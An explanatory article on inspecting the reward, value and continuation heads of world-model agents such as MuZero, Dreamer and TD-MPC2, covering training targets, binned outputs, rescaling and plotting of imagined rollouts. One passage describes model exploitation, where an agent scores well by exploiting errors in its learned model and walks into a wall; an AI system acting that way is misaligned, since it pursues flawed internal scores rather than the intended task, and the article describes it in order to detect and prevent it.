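# Inspecting learned reward and value predictors in world-model agents such as MuZero and Dreamer

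## How world-model agents imagine and score the future

A world-model agent is a program that learns to predict how its environment responds to actions, then uses those predictions to choose its actions or practise them. The best-known examples are MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and Dreamer, a family of agents from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Both use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards that follow its actions. A predicted future contains no real rewards, so these agents must also predict the rewards, and their designers give them separate outputs for this. Anyone with access to the program can read those outputs, which makes them unusually direct evidence of the outcomes an agent predicts, provided the reader knows what the numbers mean.

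### A corridor with a coin

A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. There is a coin in cell 5, and the robot stands in one of the other cells. The robot's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are a step left and a step right. A step left from cell 1 leaves it in place because of the wall. After every action, the environment returns a number called the *reward*, which is 1 if the robot reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. Reaching the coin also ends the episode. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Two examples are "always step right" and "step left or right at random".

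Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the *return* is the sum of all rewards after this shrinking. The *value function* gives the return to expect from each state under a given policy. In the notation of *TransZero* (2025), a recent variant of MuZero, with the policy left implicit:

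V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s

With γ = 0.9, the values in the corridor come out as follows.

| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Left or right at random | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin is in the same place in every row, but cell 3 has a value of 0.90 for a robot that walks straight to the coin and about half that for one that dithers. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the cell. Value also differs from reward. Only one step in the corridor gives a reward, yet every cell has a positive value under the first two policies. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls.

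### Imagined rollouts and the need for a reward head

A real robot does not receive its cell number. It receives a camera picture, perhaps a blurred one, and has to work out from this and earlier pictures where it is. The program stores the result as a *latent state*, a vector of numbers that represents the situation internally. A *world model* is the learned part of the agent that predicts what follows from an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as a probability distribution over the next latent state, the next observation and the reward, given the present latent state and action:

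p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Many systems predict only some of these quantities. Zidan and colleagues trace the idea of a world model to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who paired a controller with a module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. They credit later work by David Ha and Schmidhuber with showing that an agent can train entirely inside simulations it generates itself. Outside reinforcement learning, the term "world model" now covers video generators and much else, but within the field it often means just a learned transition function and a reward predictor.

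An *imagined rollout* is a sequence of latent states that the world model produces without new observations. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts Dreamer's world model for testing trained agents, describes how the model learns to do this. During training, one network infers the latent state from what the agent observed, while another learns to predict that state without seeing the current observation. Only the predicting network runs during imagination. Given a picture of cell 3 and the action "right" twice, the corridor robot's model could produce a latent state for cell 4 and then one for cell 5 without receiving another picture. Each application of the model to its own previous output is an *unroll step*.

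The robot reaches the coin in that rollout only in imagination, so the environment doesn't give it the reward of 1. The agent has only latent states, which are vectors of numbers, and it must convert them into rewards before it can prefer a rollout that ends at the coin to one that ends at the wall. World-model agents therefore have a *reward head*. A *head* is a small output network that computes one quantity from the latent state, and the reward head predicts the reward of a single step.

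*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) improves a robot's existing policy by training a small steering network inside a frozen world model. Learning a new task there requires a reward, which comes from a learned classifier that detects success from the latent state. The world model also replays old tasks so that the steering network does not forget them. This rehearsal needs no reward, because the network only has to copy its own earlier behaviour. Trained entirely in imagination, the system raised average success on eight simulated tasks from 63.7% to 74.8%.

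Rollouts are short and can end before reaching a reward, so the agent needs one more output. A *value head* predicts discounted future reward from the state where a rollout stops. Suppose the corridor robot stands in cell 1 and imagines only two steps ahead. Two steps right lead to cell 3, two steps left leave it in cell 1, and neither rollout contains any reward. If the value head has learned the "always right" row of the table, the rightward rollout scores 0 + 0 + 0.9² × 0.90 = 0.73 and the leftward one scores 0 + 0 + 0.9² × 0.73 = 0.59, so the robot goes right.

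The same arithmetic shows that an error in the head can change what the robot does. If the head wrongly outputs 1.2 for cell 1, the leftward rollout scores 0.97, and the robot walks into the wall while doing well by its own estimates. Behaviour that scores well in the learned model because the model is wrong is called *model exploitation*. Tharwat and colleagues expect it in their own system and add a training term that keeps the robot's actions close to those of the original policy.

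### Three designs

MuZero imagines possible futures each time it chooses a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected networks. The first turns recent observations, such as a Go board or Atari screens, into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a candidate action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. The third takes a latent state and predicts a value and a *policy prior*, a set of probabilities that tells the search which actions to try first. MuZero's *planner*, the procedure that compares imagined futures, is Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows likely actions down a tree of imagined positions until it reaches the edge, adds one new position with an unroll step, and passes the reward and value estimates back up to the positions above.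 After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. Training doesn't require the latent state to hold enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero performed well without this requirement, matching AlphaZero, a predecessor that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi, and setting a record across 57 Atari games. But it also means that nobody can directly watch what MuZero imagines, and only the reward, value and policy heads are readable.

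Dreamer does its imagining during training. Its third generation, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), has a world model with a reward head, an output for whether the episode continues, and a decoder that reconstructs the original input. Starting from remembered situations, the world model and a policy network, the *actor*, generate imagined rollouts of 16 steps. A value head, called the *critic*, estimates the return beyond those steps, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. The actor then runs in the real environment without any lookahead. Dreamer's discount is 0.997, so a reward loses half its weight only after about 230 steps. If an agent earns a steady reward at every step, the first 16 steps account for less than 5% of the return, and the critic has to estimate the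 rest. The decoder, which MuZero lacks, can turn an imagined rollout back into pictures for an inspector to examine. It also shapes the latent state. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals in turn, they found that Dreamer's performance depends mainly on reconstruction and less on reward and value prediction.

TD-MPC2 plans at every step, as MuZero does, but over continuous actions such as the forces at a robot's joints, where no search can list every option. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, have the planner sample many short action sequences, some of them from a policy prior, and score each one in a latent model with no decoder. For a sequence of H actions the score is

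R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(z_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H)

where z is the latent state, R the reward head and Q a value head that reads the next action along with the latent state. The planner shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored well, repeats this a fixed number of times, carries out the first action only, and then plans afresh from the next observation. This is the two-step corridor calculation on a larger scale. Hansen and colleagues ran the method on 104 simulated control tasks without retuning it for any of them.

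### Where these families stand now

Researchers are still building new systems in all three lines. The *Nature* version of Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration, scored above MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the compute, and became the first program to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human examples. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, then rebuilt the agent around a large video model. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict *Minecraft* video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its designers then attach a reward head and train it on events marked in the recordings. They train a value head only in the last phase, on imagined rollouts, with the video model frozen. The agent found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long test episodes without practising in the real game. That rate is low for a task that takes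 an experienced player about 20 minutes, but no earlier agent had managed it from recordings alone.

A person playing inside the imagined *Minecraft* completed 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. Such flaws matter more once a policy trains inside the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, says that video models are useful for training only if their action effects, rewards and resets are accurate, and that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

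Later agents based on MuZero handle more kinds of task. EfficientZero V2 extends the approach to continuous actions and needs less experience. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on it, and *Reason to Play* (2026) uses it as the model-based agent in a comparison with human game learners. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies how one such agent learns many games together. An earlier design, UniZero, mastered *Pong*, but its performance on *Seaquest* collapsed partway through training. The paper's replacement, ScaleZero, routes different inputs through different sub-networks, and a single model performed about as well as specialised agents across Atari games, simulated control and text adventures.

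*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) presents Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2. Newt keeps TD-MPC2's reward head, value head and planner, and was trained on 200 tasks at once with a written instruction for each. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Newt with MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict rewards and next latent states only to improve the latent state its policy and value networks read. MR.Q doesn't use these predictions to plan or choose actions, yet it matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks with much less computation. The paper concludes that much of the performance usually credited to planning comes from the representation, though this may not hold generally.

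### What an inspector asks

Someone who opens up one of these agents and finds a head with the output 0.90 has three things to settle:

1. What does the head predict?
2. Is the prediction right?
3. Does the agent act on it?

In the corridor, 0.90 at cell 3 is exactly the discounted return of a robot that always steps right. It is nearly double the value for a robot that moves at random, and it is wrong as the reward of the next step. Which of these quantities the number is meant to predict depends on how the designers trained the head. Researchers can then test its accuracy by starting the robot in cell 3 many times, letting it run, and comparing the average return with 0.90.

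An accurate head may still have little effect on what the agent does next. Overwriting the value head's output in TD-MPC2 changes how the planner ranks candidate sequences and can change the agent's behaviour at once. The same edit to a fully trained Dreamer agent has no effect, because the critic is used only to train the actor. MuZero falls in between. It still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation, which leaves the choice of move entirely to the policy prior.

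## What each head is trained to predict and how to read its output

During training, a head outputs a number for a latent state, and a *loss* function measures how far that number is from a *training target*, the number the head should have given. Training adjusts the network to reduce this gap, so what a head learns to predict depends on where its targets come from. Some targets are rewards that the environment returned. Others include the agent's own estimates, and a head can match those perfectly while being wrong about the environment.

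### MuZero

MuZero's training takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the latent state at its start, and applies the world model five times in a row, using the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues add up the errors of all the outputs along the way:

loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here rₖ, vₖ and pₖ are the reward, value and policy prior after k unroll steps, and u, z and π are their training targets. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The loss places no other constraint on the latent state, an approach known as *value equivalence*.

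The reward head's training target, u, is the reward the environment gave at that step. Go, chess and shogi give no reward before the final result, so Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward term out of the loss. Any reward output in a chess-playing MuZero is meaningless, because it was never trained.

The value head needs a training target for a sum that runs far into the future. In Atari, MuZero combines the next ten real rewards with an estimate of everything after them:

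zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ, with n = 10

The symbol ν is the *search value*, the estimate that the tree search produced when the agent was in that later state. With n = 2, this sum has the same form as the one that gave 0.73 for the corridor robot's two imagined steps to the right, except that the agent has actually taken the steps and the search value replaces the value head's output.

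MuZero's value head is trained partly on its own estimates, because its target includes a search value that depends on the head. The discount in Atari is 0.997, so if an agent earns a steady reward, the ten real rewards in the target make up only 3% of the return, and the search value supplies the other 97%. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that reuses old recordings, reduces the number of real rewards (n) to five and replaces the search value with the output of a recent copy of the value head.

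In board games, the training target is the undiscounted final result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An output of 0.6 could mean 80% wins and 20% losses, or 60% wins and 40% draws.

MuZero's logs may contain two numbers labelled "value" for the same time step: the value head's direct output for the current latent state, and the search value, which averages the rewards and values found across the whole tree. The two can differ, and the search value is the one used in later training targets.

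MuZero also has no output for whether an episode has ended. Its search can continue past checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same value there. The designers intended the values to stay flat after an imagined game ends.

### Dreamer

Dreamer's reward head learns from observed rewards too. The *continuation head* has a training target of 1 if the episode continued and 0 if it ended, and its output is a probability. Both heads learn from replayed experience, meaning recorded sequences, along with the decoder. In the *Nature* paper, Hafner and colleagues add their three errors:

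loss = −ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)

where x is the observation, r the reward, c the continuation flag and s the latent state. Each term is small when the network gave a high probability to what really happened.

Dreamer's reward head is trained on latent states from the network that sees the current observation. In an imagined rollout, it receives states from the predicting network, on which it was not directly trained. Dreamer relies on other loss terms to make the two kinds of state similar. MuZero trains its heads directly on the unrolled states, up to five steps ahead.

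The reward heads also take different inputs. MuZero predicts the reward from a latent state and an action, so the coin in the corridor shows up at cell 4 with the action "right". Dreamer's reward head uses only the state in which the robot arrives, so the coin shows up at cell 5. Plots of the two should therefore be offset by one step.

The critic learns mainly from imagined rollouts, in which the rewards and continuation flags are themselves outputs of heads. Its training target is the *λ-return* (lambda-return), which the program computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

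Gₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λGₜ₊₁], with G_T = v_T at the last state

Here v is the critic's own output, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot imagines walking from cell 3 to cell 4 and then onto the coin, while the critic still gives cell 4 too low a value, 0.50. The step onto the coin has a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so c = 0 and the λ-return at cell 4 is 1. At cell 3 it is

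0 + 0.9 × [(1 − λ) × 0.50 + λ × 1]

With λ = 0 this gives 0.45, because only the critic's mistaken output counts, and with λ = 1 it gives the correct 0.90. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, sets λ to 0.95, which gives 0.88. Over a full rollout of 16 states, about half of the weight on the critic's outputs falls on the last state.

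The published λ-return formulas differ in one index. The first version of the preprint by Hafner and colleagues prints the critic's value at the next state, as above, while the *Nature* paper prints the value at the current state. Someone recomputing λ-returns from logged outputs should take the indexing from the code.

In the first version of the preprint, the critic learns only from imagined trajectories, so it would learn every error the reward head makes. The *Nature* paper also trains the critic on real rewards, using a second critic loss on recorded sequences with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined ones. The paper still says that the actor and critic learn "purely from abstract trajectories", a few paragraphs before it introduces this second loss.

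PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to a software library's version of the agent, describes how this loss trains the critic. The training target at a recorded state is the real reward that followed plus the imagined return computed from the next recorded state.

Because of this second loss, the critic can learn about a reward that the reward head misses. Suppose the reward head predicts no reward for the coin. The training target at cell 4 is then 0 in imagined rollouts and 1 in recorded ones. If training drew on both equally often, the critic's value there would settle near 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 0.23. A positive value with no predicted reward anywhere ahead of it is therefore a reason to check the reward head.

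Dreamer also keeps a slowly changing copy of the critic. The copy steadies training by keeping the critic's outputs close to its recent ones, but the λ-return does not use the copy's values. A saved agent may contain both networks, and the ordinary critic is the one to read.

### TD-MPC2 and Dreamer 4

TD-MPC2 learns reward and value from recorded steps, with the training target for value reaching only one step ahead. Hansen and colleagues write it as

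qₜ = rₜ + γQ̄(zₜ₊₁, p(zₜ₊₁))

Here r is the actual reward, p is the policy prior, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the value head. The formula assumes that the policy prior picks the next action, although the planner picks it in the real environment. The head's output is therefore the expected return from taking a given action and then following the policy prior.

TD-MPC2 has five value heads. For each training target, it picks two at random and uses the lower of their noisy estimates, which counteracts overestimation.

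TD-MPC2 sets its discount between 0.95 and 0.995 depending on the length of the task, so the scale of its value head also varies by task. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 20 at a discount of 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and about 333 at 0.997, the discount used in Dreamer and Atari MuZero. If the reward can't exceed 1 per step, a value of 90 is close to the maximum at a discount of 0.99 and impossible at 0.95.

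Dreamer 4's reward head learns to predict the reward at the current step and at each of the next eight, with a separate output layer for each distance. An inspector can therefore read a short reward forecast without unrolling the world model. But the head doesn't receive the actions taken over those eight steps, so during this training it can only learn which rewards tended to follow when the recorded human players were acting.

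The reward head also receives a task label, such as collecting wood, but the video model does not, so one can keep an imagined video fixed, change the label and see how the predicted rewards change. In *Minecraft* the rewards are 0 or 1, so an average output of 0.3 can be read as a 30% chance of success at that step. That percentage may be too high for ordinary play, because half of the training sequences came from recordings where the player completed one of the tasks.

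Dreamer 4's value head also learns from λ-returns, but it lacks the second loss on recorded rewards that the *Nature* version of Dreamer uses. Errors in the reward head therefore pass into the value head uncorrected.

### From bins to a number

Most of these heads assign probabilities to a set of fixed values, called *bins*, as a classifier does with categories. A formula then converts the probabilities into a single number. The heads are designed this way because rewards and returns can be 0.01 in one environment and 100,000 in another, and a network trained on squared errors becomes unstable when the numbers are large.

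A training target rarely falls exactly on a bin, so *two-hot encoding* splits it between the two nearest bins, with more weight on the closer one. If the bins are whole numbers, 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4, which gives a weighted average of 3.7. The loss is the *cross-entropy*, which is smallest when the head's probabilities match the average weight each bin gets in the training targets.

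In Atari, MuZero has 601 bins at the whole numbers from −300 to 300. They don't stand for points directly, because MuZero first compresses each reward and return x. For positive x the formula is

h(x) = √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x

so a return of 100 becomes 9.15. The top bin corresponds to a return of about 58,700, and the output can never exceed that. The board-game versions skip all this and learn single numbers from squared errors.

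Dreamer's bins are themselves unevenly spaced. They come from the function

symexp(y) = sign(y)(e^|y| − 1)

applied to evenly spaced points from −20 to 20. The documentation page PyTorch's *SymExpTwoHot* gives 255 as the default number of bins. The first bin above zero is at 0.17, the bins on either side of 100 are at about 95 and 112, and the last is at 485 million. With a top bin that large, a stray probability of one in a million there would add 485 to the output.

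The *Nature* paper describes the reward head in two inconsistent ways. In one sentence, the head learns from squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which would require only a single output, but the Methods section describes two-hot bins. PyTorch's guide supports both. The width of the head's output layer shows which version an agent uses.

### A ten per cent chance of 100

Suppose the return from some state is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the average return is 10. Even if the head has learned these probabilities perfectly, the number computed from its output depends on whether we average over the bins before or after undoing the compression.

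Suppose a value head puts 90% probability on a return of 0 and 10% on a return of 100. In the *Nature* version of Dreamer, each bin stands for a raw return, and the program averages those to get 10. MuZero averages the compressed values and then undoes the compression. Since h(100) = 9.15, the compressed average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9.15 = 0.915, which converts back to a return of 2.66. The first version of Dreamer's preprint also averaged before converting back, but on a logarithmic scale where 100 becomes ln(101) = 4.62. That average is 0.462, which converts back to e^0.462 − 1, or about 0.59.

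| Agent | What it averages | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, *Nature* version | raw returns | 10 |
| MuZero in Atari | square-root scale, then inverts | 2.66 |
| Dreamer, first preprint | logarithmic scale, then inverts | 0.59 |

The three numbers express the same prediction. Someone who ran MuZero from this state a thousand times would find an average return of about 10 and might conclude that the value head was badly wrong, although its probabilities were exact. The low number also affects MuZero's behavior, because its search receives only this converted number and so ranks a certain return of 3 above this gamble. An agent that averaged raw returns would rank the gamble higher. The transform therefore makes MuZero act as if it were risk-averse, though its purpose was only to handle rewards of different sizes.

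The bin probabilities contain information that the single number loses. In this example, MuZero's head puts 90% on bin 0, 8.5% on bin 9 and 1.5% on bin 10. Converted back from the compressed scale, these bins represent returns of 0, 97.1 and 117.4, which average 10.01 when weighted by probability. The extra 0.01 comes from splitting the return between bins on the compressed scale. An inspector can therefore recover the average return and also see that it comes from a rare large win. The same check applies to TD-MPC2, which has 101 bins on a logarithmic scale.

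The whole distribution also shows whether a head that outputs 0 has learned to do so. In Dreamer, the last layers of the reward head and critic are set to zero before training so that the agent starts without imaginary rewards. An untrained head therefore spreads its probability evenly over all 255 bins, and the positive and negative bins cancel out to 0. A head that has learned to predict no reward also outputs 0, but it puts nearly all of its probability on the bin at zero.

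A reward head can spread probability over two neighbouring bins even when it predicts a single, certain reward. In Dreamer's *Minecraft* task, the agent receives 0.01 for each heart of health it regains. Two-hot encoding, as described in the documentation for PyTorch's `torchrl.objectives.two_hot_encode`, divides a number between the two nearest bins according to its distance from each, so a certain reward of 0.01 becomes a weight of about 6% on the bin at 0.17 and 94% on the bin at 0. A 6% chance of a reward of 0.17 and a 94% chance of no reward would produce the same weights. Only probability on bins that are far apart indicates that the head predicts different outcomes.

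The value heads also understate randomness in the distant future, because their training targets contain averages. If the gamble above pays out a hundred steps later, Dreamer's imagined rollout ends long before the result. The critic's value at the last imagined state is already an average of about 10, so the target at the start is always near 10. The head then learns a single peak near 10 (allowing for the discount), and it shows a separate peak for each outcome only in states close to the payout.

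### Which head moves the action

A head can affect behaviour when the agent chooses a real action, or earlier, when training shapes the policy.

| Agent | Outputs that enter each real decision | Outputs that act only through training |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | reward, value, policy prior | none |
| MuZero, board games | value, policy prior | none |
| TD-MPC2 | reward, value, policy prior | none |
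| Dreamer, *Nature* version | actor | reward, continuation, critic |
| Dreamer 4 | policy head | reward, value |

TD-MPC2 depends on its reward and value heads most directly. For each real action, the planner scores 512 candidate sequences in each of at least six rounds. Each score combines three reward-head outputs and one value-head output. The policy prior supplies only 24 of the 512 sequences, so these scores can easily lead the planner to favor other sequences.

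In MuZero the policy prior has more power, because it decides which values the search ever looks at. At each imagined position, the search follows the action with the highest score. Leaving out a term that barely matters at 50 simulations, the score is

Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average return found so far after action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the policy prior's probability for the action, N(a) counts the visits to it and N counts the visits to all actions there. Take an action with a prior of 1% that the search has not yet tried after 49 visits to others. Its score is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.09. If another action scores 0.5, the search keeps passing over the first one, however good the state behind it is. The value head might give that state a very high value, but the search never asks for it.

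Evaluating the heads on every possible action will produce some values that played no part in MuZero's choice. The search's visit counts show which values did. Training also moves the policy prior toward these counts, so the heads influence later decisions through the prior as well.

In Dreamer, the predictive heads can only explain how the deployed actor learned its behavior. A saved agent contains only the latest critic, but the actor learned most of its behavior from earlier versions with different outputs. To find out whether the critic's value for a state affected the actor, a researcher would have to change that value during training and compare the resulting actors.

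### What normalisation discards

The agent usually rescales a head's output before using it to choose an action. Rescaling lets one set of parameters work in games with very different scores, but it removes information that an inspector might expect to find in the agent's behaviour.

MuZero rescales inside each search:

rescaled Q = (Q − lowest Q in the tree) ÷ (highest Q in the tree − lowest Q in the tree)

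If the lowest and highest returns in a tree are 2.60 and 2.61, rescaling turns them into 0 and 1, just as it would 10 and 500. The search then behaves the same way in both cases, although the choice matters far more in the second. Rescaled values also can't show whether the agent's prospects are good or bad, because the best option in a hopeless position still becomes 1. An inspector therefore needs the values from before rescaling.

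Dreamer leaves the critic's outputs on their raw scale and rescales only the advantage used to train the actor. The *advantage* is the λ-return minus the critic's value, so it is positive when an imagined future went better than the critic predicted. Hafner and colleagues divide it by S, a running estimate of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, or by 1 if S is smaller than 1. An advantage of 50 in a game where S is 500 and an advantage of 0.5 in a game where S is 5 both become 0.1, so they change the actor equally. If the critic outputs 400 in the first game and 4 in the second, that therefore doesn't mean the actor learned to pursue the first outcome a hundred times as strongly.

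Within one game, advantages keep their proportions, so a large advantage still counts for more than a small one. The lower limit on S also preserves some absolute scale. If all returns lie between 0 and 0.5, their differences stay small, and the loss term that rewards random exploration has relatively more influence.

Dreamer 4 also discards the proportions by training its policy on only the sign of the advantage, so an advantage of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.8. Training raises the probability of actions in states where the advantage is zero or positive and lowers it where the advantage is negative. This is meant to keep tasks with large returns from dominating those with small ones. A separate term keeps the policy close to what it learned from human players.

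Dreamer 4's training averages states with positive advantages and states with negative advantages separately, then gives both averages equal weight. If a batch contains 990 positive states and 10 negative ones, each negative state counts 99 times as much as each positive one. If the value head is too high by only 0.02 in some state, every action there with a true advantage between 0 and 0.02 gets a negative estimated advantage, and training discourages actions it should encourage. An inspector should therefore check whether value-head errors change the sign of the advantage, even when they look negligible on the scale of the returns.

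## Displaying anticipated reward and value along imagined futures

A reward or value head outputs one number for each latent state. To see what an agent's model predicts over time, an inspector runs the heads at every step of an imagined rollout and plots their outputs beside the real outcome.

### The procedure

1. Pick a moment in a recorded episode and feed the agent its observations up to that point. The agent's *encoder*, the network that turns observations into latent states, then computes the starting state.
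2. Fix a sequence of actions.
3. Apply the world model once per action, without giving it any new observations.
4. At each step, record the reward, the value and (in Dreamer) the continuation probability. Keep the bin probabilities as well as the converted numbers.
5. Collect the real rewards, frames and episode end for the same actions.
6. Plot everything on one time axis, with decoded frames underneath if there is a decoder.

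It helps to add one derived line, a running forecast of the whole return from the start of the rollout:

Fₖ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏvₖ

Here k is the number of imagined steps so far, and r and v are the outputs of the reward and value heads. In Dreamer, each term must also be multiplied by the continuation probabilities that come before it.

Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 2, steps left by mistake and then walks to the coin. Its value head has learned the "always right" values, and all its heads are accurate.

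| Step | Action | Cell reached | Reward | Continuation | Value | Running forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | – | – | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 3 | right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 4 | right | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 5 | right | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.66 |

The value rises from step 1 to step 4 only because the robot is getting closer to a coin that the value head already included in its estimate. The running forecast changes once, at the step to the left, where the detour lowers it by 0.15. If the reward head failed to predict the coin's reward, the forecast would fall to 0 at step 5, showing the inspector where to look for the error. In an environment with chance events, the forecast can also change because the imagined future was lucky or unlucky.

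The closest published example is in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022). Its agent, IRIS, learns Atari games inside a model that turns each frame into a short list of symbols and predicts the next list. The paper shows rows of imagined frames, each row starting from one real frame, with a yellow box wherever the model predicts a positive reward and a red box wherever it predicts the end of the episode. In *Breakout*, the yellow boxes fall on frames where the ball breaks a brick, and the red ones on frames where the player misses the ball. The rows don't show value, so readers can't see what the agent's value network predicts after the last frame.

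### Which actions, and how many rollouts

When a world model imagines a future from recorded actions, every imagined step has a real counterpart. Micheli and colleagues gave IRIS the first two frames of a *Pong* episode it had not trained on, along with the recorded actions. After 120 games of training, the model reproduced the ball's path, the players' movements and the change in the score. Hafner and colleagues ran a longer test with Dreamer, using five real images and the recorded actions to decode 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. In robotics, *DREAMSTEER* (2026) starts from a single real frame and shows real and predicted frames side by side.

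Replay covers only what the agent did. To see where its policy leads inside the model, the inspector lets the actor or the search choose each action during the rollout. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) shows 59 such steps after five real frames, using a version of Dreamer that learns without reconstruction. These actions have no recorded outcome, but if the environment is a simulator that can return to a saved state, the inspector can run them from the same starting point. Otherwise, the predictions can be compared with the recording only until the first action that differs from it. The model is also often less accurate on actions the agent has rarely tried.

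The inspector can also choose the actions by hand to see why the agent did not do something else. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) found that showing people an imagined alternative was not enough to explain the agent's choice. It added a model that works in reverse, predicting how the world would have had to look for the agent to prefer the alternative action. Showing people this predicted state significantly increased their understanding of the policy.

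Comparing two action sequences means little if the model hardly uses the action. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) gives a quick check, which is to replace the true action with one from another moment and measure how much the error of the next prediction grows. In LeWorldModel, which learns to predict latent states from images and actions without any reward or decoder, the error rose 29-fold in a task of pushing a T-shaped block and 16-fold in a task of walking between two rooms. It only doubled in a task of moving a cube, where the model predicted worse than a rule that assumes everything keeps its current velocity.

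The number of rollouts matters when the model is random. Dreamer and IRIS sample each next latent state from a probability distribution, so the same start and actions can lead to different futures. Micheli and colleagues started four rollouts of *Kung Fu Master* from a frame that shows only the player, and the model produced different types and numbers of enemies in each. A single rollout would have suggested that the model predicted one particular set of enemies. Rare events require even more rollouts. If a reward appears in 10% of imagined futures, ten rollouts will all miss it about 35% of the time.

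Some of the variation between Dreamer's rollouts doesn't reflect randomness in the environment. Dreamer mixes 1% uniform noise into the distributions from which it draws latent states, so its rollouts differ slightly even in a corridor where nothing is random. MuZero's model doesn't sample latent states, so it gives one rollout per action sequence, and only the bin probabilities can show that several outcomes are possible.

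### Where the pictures come from

Dreamer already has a decoder, but anyone inspecting MuZero or TD-MPC2 has to add one. If the decoder trains together with the agent, its reconstruction loss also changes the latent states, so the inspected agent differs from the original. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance relatively unchanged but made its model more faithful to the environment. Burchi and Timofte train their decoder without altering the latent states by blocking its gradients from the rest of the network.

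For an agent that has finished training, the inspector can freeze everything and train a decoder afterwards. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, did this for LeWorldModel, whose latent state is a vector of 192 numbers, and arranged the results in three rows:

- the actual frames
- the frames after encoding and decoding, with no prediction involved
- the decoded frames of the imagined rollout

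Differences between the top two rows come from the encoder or decoder, and only those between the bottom two come from the world model. In the two-room task, the middle row closely matched the actual frames, so the inspector could trust the bottom row, which showed the imagined agent stuck at the dividing wall while the real one walked through the doorway. In the block-pushing task, the decoder's error on new frames was only 3.7 times smaller than the error from using a fixed average image. Bansal and colleagues use those pictures to locate the block but don't treat blur as a fault of the world model.

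The same arrangement works for the heads. For each moment, an inspector can plot the real return, the value head's output on the encoded real frame, and its output on the unrolled latent state. If the return from a state is 0.90 and the head gives 0.90 on the encoded frame but 0.50 on the unrolled state, the error arose during unrolling. If it gives 0.50 on both, the head is wrong even on encoded real frames.

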